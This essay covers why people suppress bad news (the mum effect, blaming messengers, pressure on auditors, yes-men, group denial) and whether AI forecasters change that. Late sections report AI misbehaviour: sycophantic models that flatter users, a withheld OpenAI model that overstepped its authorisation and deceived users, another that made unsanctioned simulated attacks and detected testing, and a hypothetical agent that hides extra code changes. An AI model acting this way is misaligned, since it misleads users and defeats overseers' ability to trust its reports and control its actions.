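In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave 36 people a laboratory task, during which an experimenter announced that an absent participant should call home for good news in some sessions and bad news in others. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the absent participant came in. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 mentioned the message. However, 82% said the news was good when it was, while only 26% said it was bad when it was, even though the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Psychologists call this reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect.

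The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few participants. But nobody had asked them to deliver the message, and many people would think it kinder to let a family share its own news.

In a follow-up published in 1972, each participant waited with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. A call came with the news while that actor was away. When the actor returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other actor came back, 85% explained that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. People were more willing to talk about bad news with someone it didn't affect. In a company, engineers might discuss a late launch freely among themselves without telling the executive who promised the date.

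Later experiments found the same reluctance. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008), 165 participants gave or received a test score face to face. Those with a low score to report waited longer before starting, and some questioned whether the test was valid, which nobody did when the score was high. In another of Dibble's experiments, with 114 participants, reluctance rose steadily as the score fell.

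Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. They may not want to upset the recipient, or they may not want the recipient to think badly of them. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson that supports the second, more selfish motive. Participants had to tell someone the result of a test. They took much longer to deliver a bad result than a good one when they believed this person was watching them through a two-way mirror, but delivered both equally fast when they believed they were out of sight.

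Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, got a different answer by asking 309 students to imagine glimpsing a close friend's exam score and then being asked about it by the friend. On a scale from 1 to 7, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance more than six times as strongly as fear of being blamed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email.

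Both results could be right, because people worry more about a friend's feelings than a stranger's. An employee with bad news for a boss is probably closer to Bond and Anderson's case, since the boss decides on pay and promotion. If so, anonymity should help, though it may not remove the reluctance entirely. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders in every city except Madrid sent back more postcards with good news than with bad. The finders had little reason to worry about their image, because the recipient didn't know who they were.

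Professionals also delay or soften bad news. Dibble's 2008 review mentions that workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to announce a refusal of aid than an approval. *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* reports that doctors often play down how serious an illness is because they fear the patient will lose hope.

People seem readier to deliver bad news when it is clearly their job. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who had to tell junior managers whether the company had approved their budget requests. The students most often delivered refusals face to face, although the researchers had expected them to send memos. However, they were giving the news to people below them in the hierarchy, who could not punish them for it.

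There is less evidence on how employees pass bad news up to their superiors. In 1986 Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani gave anonymous questionnaires to over 300 employees of a large public utility. Employees who trusted their supervisors admitted to distorting less of what they passed up, and those with unclear responsibilities admitted to distorting more. The Decision Lab's summary of the study also cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded that year. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers how likely an engine failure was, they put it between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while a senior manager put it at 1 in 100,000.

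The Decision Lab suggests that each level of management made the risk look somewhat smaller. But to turn the engineers' 1 in 250 into the manager's 1 in 100,000 over four levels, each level would have had to cut the risk by a factor of about 4.5, which is more than polite softening. The manager may have had a separate estimate that wasn't based on the engineers' figure.

### Disliking the messenger

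People hold bad news against whoever brings it, even when the messenger plainly had no part in the outcome. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments that found this, and *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In the first experiment, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a second assistant read it out. Losers rated the second assistant as less likeable than winners did. In another, people imagined that one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and a second nurse scheduled their next appointment. A bad result lowered their rating of the nurse who gave the news but not of the nurse who scheduled the appointment.

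The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected. This works against accurate forecasters, because a warning is most useful when nobody expected the problem.

Participants also thought the messenger wanted them to get bad news. In one task, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought that the researcher who told them had been hoping they would lose. In one of the studies, people also judged bringers of bad news to be less competent. So a leader may sincerely believe that the analyst with the 15% forecast is hostile and not very good at the job. This makes it even harder for outsiders to tell whether a leader who calls a tool unreliable believes it or is making an excuse.

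Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* similarly reports that people found criticism slightly less unfair if the critic said the aim was to help.

One team ran all eleven experiments, and disliking a stranger over $2 is very different from cutting an analyst's budget. A boss who resents a messenger can still act on the message.

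### Pressure on internal auditors

Internal auditors check a company's records and controls from inside it, so their position is closer to that of a tool that exposes leaders. Larry Rittenberg, a retired professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America and interviewed audit heads around the world, according to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*.

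Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of respondents in the survey said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding. 49.0% said they had been ordered not to audit high-risk areas, and 31.5% said they had been ordered to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else. It says the pressure ranged from threats of dismissal to cuts in staff and budgets.

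The first figure counts anyone who had received such an order even once, presumably including some who refused. An auditor with an 8% chance of receiving one each year has a 57% chance of receiving at least one in ten years, so the survey is consistent with most audits going ahead without interference. The president of the auditors' professional institute told the Journal of Accountancy, "I wouldn't want to suggest that it is commonplace." The survey also covered only auditors, and an executive might remember the same conversation as an attempt to correct a mistake.

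A later worldwide survey found lower numbers. The finance magazine CFO reports that 23% of participants had felt pressure to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed to be valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Almost as many said they felt such pressure at least once a year. If so, the same auditors face it repeatedly, which suggests that some organizations or leaders are much worse than others. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ethics and Pressure* reports that 14,518 people in 166 countries took part in the whole survey, though not all of them answered every question. The institute recruited them through email lists, newsletters and social media, so they may not be typical of auditors.

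### Choosing not to know

Leaders who can avoid hearing bad news don't need to punish anyone for bringing it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, tested a related kind of avoidance with a game in which one person decides how to split money with a stranger.

Suppose someone must choose between two options that pay both them and a stranger. Option A pays the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B pays each of them $5. If the chooser knows this, taking the extra dollar is openly selfish. Now suppose the chooser can see only their own payoffs. Option A might be good or bad for the stranger, and the chooser can find out for free by clicking a button. In experiments of this kind, people chose not to find out, and they behaved significantly less generously than when they were shown the consequences. Not knowing meant they could take the $6 without deciding to hurt anyone.

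*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment that also tested other explanations. A chief executive who never asks for a forecast keeps a similar excuse, but the parallel is loose because the players wanted an excuse for harming a stranger rather than for failing.

*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) cites two studies of how people treat news about themselves, in which participants received information about how their IQ ranked against other people's. They changed their beliefs too little after bad news, and a significant fraction paid money to avoid learning their exact score. Neither happened when the researchers assigned the ranks at random. This roughly fits Hanson's argument, since people resisted the news when it reflected on them.

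People with money at stake also respond differently to good and bad news. Bénabou describes a study in which mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a good year but no more cautiously after a bad one. Ordinary investors check their portfolios online far more often on days when the market is up.

### When a bonus depends on agreement

Subordinates may tell a boss what the boss already thinks even when the boss wants the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this can happen when a worker's pay depends on a supervisor's judgement. The supervisor can't see how hard the worker has researched a question. But if the supervisor also knows something about the question, a worker who did the research should usually arrive at a similar answer. The supervisor therefore takes agreement as evidence of effort, which gives the worker a reason to agree.

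In an example with invented numbers, a worker has to report how many weeks late a product will be. The bonus is $1,000 minus $10 times the square of the difference between the number the worker reports and the supervisor's own estimate. The worker's research suggests ten weeks, but a colleague says the supervisor expects two. The worker thinks the supervisor is equally likely to expect two weeks or ten.

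| Worker's report | Bonus if the supervisor expects 2 weeks | Bonus if the supervisor expects 10 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks (honest) | $360 | $1,000 | $680 |
| 6 weeks | $840 | $840 | $840 |
| 2 weeks | $1,000 | $360 | $680 |

The worker reports six weeks, expecting to earn $160 more than by being honest. The supervisor can't correct for this, because a worker who found six weeks and had heard no rumour would report the same. So the supervisor loses part of what the worker learned, despite never asking for flattery.

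A flat salary would remove a worker's reason to slant a report toward the boss's view, but also much of the reason to do the research. Prendergast shows that a company may still be better off without the bonus. Workers' incentive to conform also makes the company likely to leave more decisions to people at the top. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *“Yes Men,” Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the right contract can get both effort and honest reports. If they are right, companies can avoid the problem by changing how they pay people. Prediction markets avoid it by paying people for agreeing with the outcome instead of with the boss, but only on questions that someone can later settle.

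*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Block, 2001) argues that companies full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so yes-men are really a problem in government. This argument is close to Kling's point about competition and has the same weakness, since a company can survive small losses for a very long time.

### When denial spreads

The worker in Prendergast's model knows the truth but reports a distorted version of it, whereas people in Bénabou's model of groupthink deceive themselves. In Bénabou's model, everyone in a group sees the same bad news about a joint project, and each person can either accept it and stop wasting effort or put it out of mind and keep looking forward to success.

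Whether people accept bad news or deny it depends on what their colleagues do. If colleagues ignore the news and carry on in a way that makes the losses worse, as when a bank keeps buying bad mortgages, the truth becomes more painful and denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". But sometimes carrying on helps the group even when the news is bad, as when a losing sports team keeps trying. Other people's optimism then makes the truth easier to bear, so denial doesn't spread. A team working weekends to meet an unlikely launch date may be in this position.

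Let G be what each member gains if everyone carries on with a sound project, and D what each loses if everyone carries on with a flawed one. Let p be the chance, before the news arrives, that the project is sound, and k the share of each member's result that depends on the others. With the letters changed, Bénabou's condition is

(1 − p) × (G + D) < k × D

When this holds, the same group can settle into either realism or denial, as long as its members care about hope neither too little nor too much.

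Suppose each manager in a group stands to gain or lose $100,000, p is 80% and k is 70%. The left side is 0.2 × $200,000, or $40,000, and the right side is $70,000, so the condition holds. Suppose also that the effort of carrying on is as bad for each manager as losing $10,000. Looking forward to gaining a dollar is worth 35 cents to them now, and dreading the loss of a dollar is as bad as losing 35 cents now. The table shows how one manager fares after bad news, in thousands of dollars.

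| | Colleagues accept the news and stop | Colleagues deny it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Manager accepts the news | 0 | −94.5 |
| Manager denies the news | −5 | −89 |

Among realists, a manager who denies bad news spends $10,000 on effort and loses $30,000 but enjoys $35,000 worth of hope, ending up $5,000 worse off than one who accepts it. Among deniers, a manager who accepts the news still loses $70,000 through the others' actions and suffers $24,500 worth of dread, for a total of $94,500. Joining in the denial costs $110,000 in effort and losses but brings $21,000 worth of hope, for a slightly smaller net loss of $89,000. The hope is worth less here because people who habitually ignore bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. Each manager therefore does best by copying the others, even though each would be $89,000 better off if everyone accepted the news than if everyone denied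 it.

Worse news can end denial. With these numbers, a loss of $150,000 each would be just enough to make a manager accept the truth. But Bénabou shows that in groups whose members' outcomes depend closely enough on one another, worse news can instead push realists into denial.

Denial also spreads more easily from leaders to staff than from staff to leaders. Workers may lose their jobs if managers press on with a bad plan, but managers lose little if workers try too hard. Workers therefore have more reason to share their managers' illusions than managers have to share theirs.

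A group in denial will refuse to listen to a member who brings up the bad news again, and may try to silence that person. This kind of denial makes the group's members worse off on average, so they would have been wise to protect dissenters before the news arrived. A company could therefore sincerely welcome a forecaster at the start of a project and turn against the forecaster later.

Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied this kind of self-deception across a whole firm or market. Some of the best evidence comes from the housing bubble before the 2008 financial crisis. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have bet their own money on house prices if they had only been hiding the danger from their bosses.

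### When the messenger is a machine

An AI forecaster has no career to protect or friend to upset, so it should remove much of the reluctance to report bad news at the start of the chain. It won't raise a 15% chance of success to 40% to please the chief executive, unless its developers have trained it on users' approval. That training would reward it for agreeing with users, much as a bonus can reward a worker for agreeing with the boss.

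The planner who typed in the question may still have to present the forecast at a meeting, and would then face the same choice as Rosen and Tesser's participants. Dibble's participants questioned the test only when the score was low, and a planner could similarly soften the 15% by adding that the tool is new and often wrong. Sending the forecast straight to the chief executive would avoid this.

Getting bad news from software wouldn't stop a chief executive from blaming someone. The messengers in the experiments that Warren describes were people, so the results don't show whether people dislike software that brings bad news. People may find it harder to believe that a program wanted them to fail, but they could easily believe it of the team that bought the program or chose the question it answered.

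Executives can also weaken an AI tool with most of the methods that auditors reported. They can cut its budget, have someone change what counts as a finding, or keep it away from high-risk areas so that it can't flag payments there. This may be easier than restricting human auditors, because a head of audit can object, resign or go to the board, while a program with less access only issues fewer alerts. Some auditors had to make way for an executive's retaliation, and a tool that can search every record overnight would suit an executive who wants to investigate a rival.

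A leader can still easily avoid bad news by not asking the forecaster, just as players in the money game could choose not to click the button. Software can make ignorance a weaker excuse if it sends its findings unasked and records when they arrived. In Bénabou's model, people find denial less appealing when they expect the bad news to resurface in a form that is hard to ignore. Leaders have no reason to expect this if the findings appear only on a dashboard that no one else can see and that they can close.

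## Whether AI forecasters remove the old obstacles

AI forecasters avoid most of the practical problems that made corporate prediction markets slow, expensive and awkward to run. They help much less when a leader doesn't want the answer. They also depend on leaders in a new way, because the best forecasts of a company's own projects need documents that its leaders control.

### How good the forecasts are now

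In September 2026 AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and machines forecast about fifty events. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. Contests this short involve a lot of luck. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring Cup but was 40th partway through the summer one.

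Metaculus also compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. By Wilson's figures, the bots trailed by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, although some of them may have been lucky.

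The Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result in July on its own test, ForecastBench, where the best AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) describes this result in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and explains why he changed his mind after writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, which has its own forecasting agent, so he has an interest in the matter, but his examples are specific. The agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. The agents still can't open some web pages, and they sometimes misapply probability or rely too much on their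 own reasoning.

Whether AI forecasters will pull further ahead is disputed. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will tie with trained people, or at least not meaningfully outperform them, at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, AI would give an organization that already has good human forecasters faster and cheaper forecasts, but not much more accurate ones. Most organizations have no such forecasters, so they could gain speed, savings and accuracy.

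These contests use questions about public events. They don't measure how well an AI forecasts a company's own launch date from its internal files.

### One forecast, from question to answer

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried an AI forecaster in July 2026 at the invitation of FutureSearch, the company that sells it. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander needed a more precise question than whether the project would succeed, so he asked the forecaster how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040.

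FutureSearch's system is a program that guides a general AI model through a research process and tells it when to hand parts of the work to other copies of the model, called subagents. In one forecast, after two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and was researching whether homes might widely adopt a particular standard for cleaning indoor air. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, with reasons and a list of 212 sources. The forecast used $8 of credits.

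The reasoning was that the project needed several things to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research had failed. The project itself planned to bring products to market in five to seven years or more, which left little time for trials and approval, and its budget of under $500m was probably too small. People might not bother with a daily nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The overall chance of success falls quickly when every step must succeed. If each of four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

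The last reason was that people might be unable to tell whether colds had halved, because the United States doesn't routinely count them and the pandemic distorted the recent figures. This is partly a flaw in the question, which the system identified. It also suggested follow-up questions, including one about a smaller reduction by 2035.

Alexander put the same question to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who gave 5% to 10% depending on how she read the wording. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts probably relied on much of the same public material, and nobody will know which was right until 2040.

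### Which obstacles remain

The table compares an AI forecaster with a prediction market on each of the difficulties that companies ran into.

| Obstacle | Prediction market | AI forecaster | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 to $40,000 of staff time per question | A few dollars, plus the time to read the answer | Mostly removed |
| Question writing | Staff choose and word each question | AI can help with the wording | Reduced |
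| Thin trading | Too few trades leave the price uninformative | No trading needed | Removed |
| Winners and losers among staff | Colleagues bet against each other | Nobody bets | Removed |
| Inside information | Every trader sees the price | The company can limit who sees the answer | Reduced |
| Threat to leaders | Staff can see a price that contradicts a promise | The answer can still contradict the promise | Left, but smaller if the answer is private |

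A thousand forecasts at $8 each would cost $8,000. If a manager spent six minutes reading each one, reading them all would take 100 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $10,000, more than producing them. The $8 price matters most for questions that nobody would have paid a team of people to answer, and for forecasts that are repeated every week as the evidence changes.

AI helps more with wording a question than with choosing one. Alexander suggests telling an ordinary chatbot to rewrite a vague question as a precise one and to check the new version with the user before forecasting. But a user who doesn't know what to worry about has no question to enter. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* is by a former Treasury official who has spoken to people building AI forecasting tools, some of them in government. Once the tools worked fairly well, these builders found that users wanted help identifying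 the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, seems to agree. At a conference in June 2026, he said that researchers should start from what policymakers care about instead of from the academic literature, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026).

AI can also answer questions about the effect of a decision, which markets handle badly. Suppose a company hires extra engineers only for projects that are in trouble. Traders know this, so they might price an on-time launch at 45% if the company hires the engineers and 70% if it doesn't, even though the engineers would help any given project. An executive who compared the two prices would conclude that hiring engineers causes delays. With an AI forecaster, the executive can ask how hiring would affect this project in its present state. FutureSearch added a feature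 for such questions after seeing a draft of Alexander's essay. However, nobody can fully check the answer, because the company will see only the result of the choice it makes.

A single AI forecaster needs no traders. Alexander also imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on each question, which would let markets cover subjects too obscure to attract human traders. But adding agents doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the team of the ten best bots did. A market might do better than the team of 274, because bots that forecast badly would lose money and have less to bet with.

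Nobody bets when an AI makes the forecasts, so no employee profits from a colleague's failure, and no trader has a reason to argue over the exact terms of a question. But the people who prepare the official sales forecast could still lose out, and they may resent software that does their job better, much as they might have resented a prediction market.

An AI forecaster makes leaks less likely because the company doesn't have to show a market price to a thousand employees. The people who already know about a secret merger could ask for a forecast and keep the answer to themselves. But the forecaster may need access to many confidential files at once, and if an outside firm runs it, the company has to trust that firm with the files.

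Privacy might also do more than low cost to make leaders accept the tool. In the first section's example, a leader lost $0.1m by keeping even a free forecaster, because an unwelcome finding would cost them $2m and had a 0.3 chance of occurring. If only the leader sees the forecast, the loss from an unwelcome finding might fall to $0.5m. The expected loss then falls from $0.6m to $0.15m, and the leader gains $0.35m by keeping the tool. But privacy also makes a finding easy to suppress, since the board and the staff never learn that it exists.

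### The hopes for a forecaster anyone can run

Optimists think low prices will change who asks for forecasts. Human superforecasters are slow and expensive to consult, so only a few institutions use them, on a few very important questions. Alexander expects people to look up AI forecasts as part of reading the news. Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, argues in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that automated forecasting could significantly improve decisions across the economy and in government. Mantic has a commercial interest in that prediction, which also depends on decision-makers using the forecasts.

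People may also find a familiar AI product easier to believe than a forecaster they don't know. Alexander points out that when a human forecaster gives an 11% chance, people often object that the number is too precise to be real, but they already expect a computer to talk that way. People listen to the election forecaster Nate Silver because of his reputation, but he can't answer everyone's questions, whereas an AI forecaster with a similar reputation could. Alexander thinks the public might gradually come to rely on such systems if they forecast well for several years.

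Outsiders can now make the forecasts that a company's leaders don't want, and this is the most important change. Executives can shut down an internal prediction market, but they can't stop a journalist, a shareholder or a competitor from asking an AI whether a product will launch on time. Metaculus reports that hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in its spring 2026 tournament, so the skill isn't confined to large firms. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are only 9 to 12 months behind the specialized forecasters. He expects investors to ask AI forecasters how much money a new project will make, which would give a company's managers a reason to ask first.

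Some outside forecasts are already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those from experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the AI systems' reasoning. Readers can also see which questions have since been settled. Bright Line Watch monitors American democracy, so its subjects include people who would have no say in whether it publishes.

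### Why good advice may still be ignored

Alexander is pessimistic about how much of this will happen. He notes that governments keep some policies that no honest expert supports, and he sees no strong reason why adding an AI expert would change that. He also sees well-informed people, including some who build or invest in AI, post false claims online that they could have quickly checked with a chatbot. If people won't take a few seconds to check a fact, cheaper forecasts may not help much.

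Alexander then did something similar when he asked both AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. His movement had recently spent a lot of money and effort on bringing about such a treaty. After an anxious moment, he decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's stubbornness.

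His reason was fair. The systems have a track record on questions such as who will win an election, but much less of one on unprecedented treaties. Alexander also says that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did. But he doesn't mention a similar doubt about the 7% forecast for colds, which was also long-range and about something unprecedented. He might have trusted the treaty forecast more readily if it had been 60%.

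Alexander could have accepted the forecast and still supported the campaign. Suppose a treaty would be worth $10 billion and a $50m campaign would raise its chance from 1% to 2%. The campaign would be worth $100m on average, twice its cost, even though it would almost certainly fail. Discounting the forecast was more comfortable than making that case, and Alexander had no bonus or promotion at stake. His reaction suggests that people may resist a forecast because they are attached to a cause, even when the forecast doesn't threaten their careers.

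Leaders also have reason to worry about their status. Tetlock told the June conference that prominent forecasters gain little from giving explicit numbers. "The best they can do is tie," he said, and they often risk losing status. A chief executive with an AI forecaster doesn't have to produce a number but still has to respond to the AI's. If the AI puts in writing that a launch has a 15% chance of being on time, and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the chief executive has in effect made a rival forecast.

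Handing the decision to the AI would avoid that comparison, but many people would object. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the same conference that predictive tools should take her up to the point of decision, after which a human should be responsible. This rule is sensible for an emergency, but under it officials will still get the blame when they overrule a forecast and are wrong.

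De Neufville thinks using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. A decision-maker can't learn from a single probability why something is likely or what would change it. He expects AI to help by answering follow-up questions in detail, which would be too expensive with a human panel. If he is right, AI weakens the cost explanation's claim that forecasts aren't useful enough to justify the trouble. But AI's answers don't help when a leader has already made up their mind and so has no questions.

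### Who controls the documents

Leaders can easily dismiss an outsider's forecast, even if they can't easily stop it. Suppose a company has met 4 of its last 10 launch dates. An outside AI forecaster, relying mainly on that record, puts the chance of the next launch being on time at 40%. A forecaster with access to the bug reports and test results would put it at 15%. The chief executive can truthfully say that the outside forecast was made without the company's internal information about the project, and not mention that this information makes an on-time launch less likely.

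The AI can produce the 15% forecast only if someone gives it access to the files, and the chief executive can refuse. Respectable reasons for refusing include protecting trade secrets and employees' privacy. Leaders can also give partial access. An AI that can read the official schedule but not the bug reports may give a more optimistic forecast, and the people who see it may not know which files the AI couldn't read.

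Internal documents also leave out some of what employees know. A prediction market let a software tester who had watched a component fail all week profit from that knowledge without telling the boss. An AI forecaster can account for the failures only if somebody wrote them down. People tend to soften bad news as they pass it up, so a status report may describe as a small risk what the tester considers a disaster. Once employees know that software analyzes their reports for senior managers, they may soften the reports further. The forecaster can partly compensate by comparing past reports with what later happened, if the company kept records of both.

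This is a disadvantage of AI compared with a market, and nobody has measured how large it is. It should be small for questions that depend on well-kept records, such as weekly sales, but it could be large for a project whose problems only a few engineers know about.

### Choosing a forecaster that agrees

A leader who can't avoid having a forecaster may still be able to choose a friendly one. Alexander notes that chatbots are generally supposed to avoid giving opinions, but that at worst they work out what a user thinks and repeat it back, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people comparing answers sometimes preferred a well-written one that agreed with the user to a correct one. Developers train models partly on such preferences, which can teach the models to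 flatter.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. This suggests that customers won't reliably reject a forecasting tool that adjusts its probabilities to please an executive. The experiments involved personal disputes and models that are now out of date, so they don't show how often today's forecasting tools do this.

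Makers of forecasting systems can train and test them against what actually happened. This gives the systems some protection, because training on outcomes rewards a model for being right, whether or not the user likes the answer. Mantic explains that most of the successful systems so far combine an ordinary AI model with a program that gathers relevant information, and it has been trying to replace the ordinary model with one trained specifically to forecast. Alexander hopes that training on outcomes will let AI systems express views on controversial subjects without simply adopting their makers' opinions.

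But an AI forecaster that is accurate on every public question could still skew its forecasts towards what a client hopes for when the client describes the project in glowing terms. When a bot forecasts an election for a tournament, no chief executive tells it how much the company needs a particular result.

Choosing among forecasters can produce a biased forecast even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose the true chance of an on-time launch is 15%, and five unbiased forecasters typically miss it by about 10 points in either direction. A leader who tries all five and keeps the most favourable will end up, on average, with a forecast of about 27%. The leader may believe that this forecaster understands the business best. Rewording the question five times would have much the same effect, and would cost very little at $8 a forecast.

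Alexander plausibly expects defence analysts to tell their audiences that AI forecasters favour their new fighter jet over a competing design. He offers this as a sign that government might use the technology, but analysts who got the opposite answer would be unlikely to present it. He thinks prediction markets will still be useful for settling disagreements between AI forecasters, because the best forecasters should win the others' money. This would help on public questions, but a company's internal launch date has no such market unless the company agrees to run one.

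### Who uses AI forecasters so far

The public evidence of routine use comes mostly from finance. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2m in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange, and FutureSearch said that it was beating the stock market by 25%. Both companies trade with their own tools, and have chosen questions where a better forecast earns money directly and no boss has promised a result.

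*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervisor agent reconciles their differences. A statistical correction then adjusts for biases such as language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than prices in heavily traded prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone, so an investor could profit from the system even if it isn't the best forecaster available. The technical report shows that Bridgewater took the idea seriously enough to develop it, but not that its managers rely on the forecasts. There is even less public evidence that banks rely on such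 forecasts.

The best evidence from government is the former Treasury official's remark that some of the people building AI forecasting tools work there. The official named no department and described tools whose users weren't sure what to ask, which sounds more like a trial than routine use. Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters to predict the risks from one of its models, but public accounts of an AI company asking an AI forecaster about its own launch dates or safety promises are hard to find. Companies may be doing this privately, since a forecast that costs a few dollars leaves no contract or procurement notice for outsiders to see. AI companies have been more open about using monitors to watch AI agents.

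In July 2026 The Economist published an AI-assisted check of past predictions in its editorials, including a 1999 suggestion about how far the price of oil could fall. This is weak evidence against the idea that organizations always hide their mistakes. But the magazine had less at stake than a chief executive whose own launch date is ten weeks away. It could turn the results into an article, and its editorials are unsigned, so few current staff had much to fear from a prediction made 27 years earlier.

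## How AI companies have treated their own unwelcome safety findings

AI companies test their models before release and monitor the AI agents that their own staff use. The results can delay a product or contradict what an executive has told the public. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acted on several serious findings. Doing so took weeks of work and brought some bad publicity. The industry's earlier record is weaker. Companies closed safety teams, fell out with researchers over unflattering work and published safety reports late, though they usually had an innocent explanation.

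### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to add a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). It also fell short in how it described its work to users. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception.

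Those two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix one failing test, and the agent also rewrites the payment code. The user can undo the extra change if the agent reports it, but nobody has a reason to look for it if the agent says it only fixed the test.

OpenAI shelved a new AI model after its own researchers raised concerns during safety tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Acting on the concerns was awkward because the news came out a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

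OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model, and on 17 November it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a successor. The report has a page on a deception test. If the successor is in effect the repaired model, the delay for customers was short, between about two and seven weeks.

Hanson's argument implies that a warning should bother leaders less before they commit themselves than afterwards, and this one came before any customer relied on the model. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month and did not withdraw it. There are reasonable grounds for treating the two models differently, since GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation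 and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before the release. But withdrawing a product that people already use would also have cost OpenAI much more.

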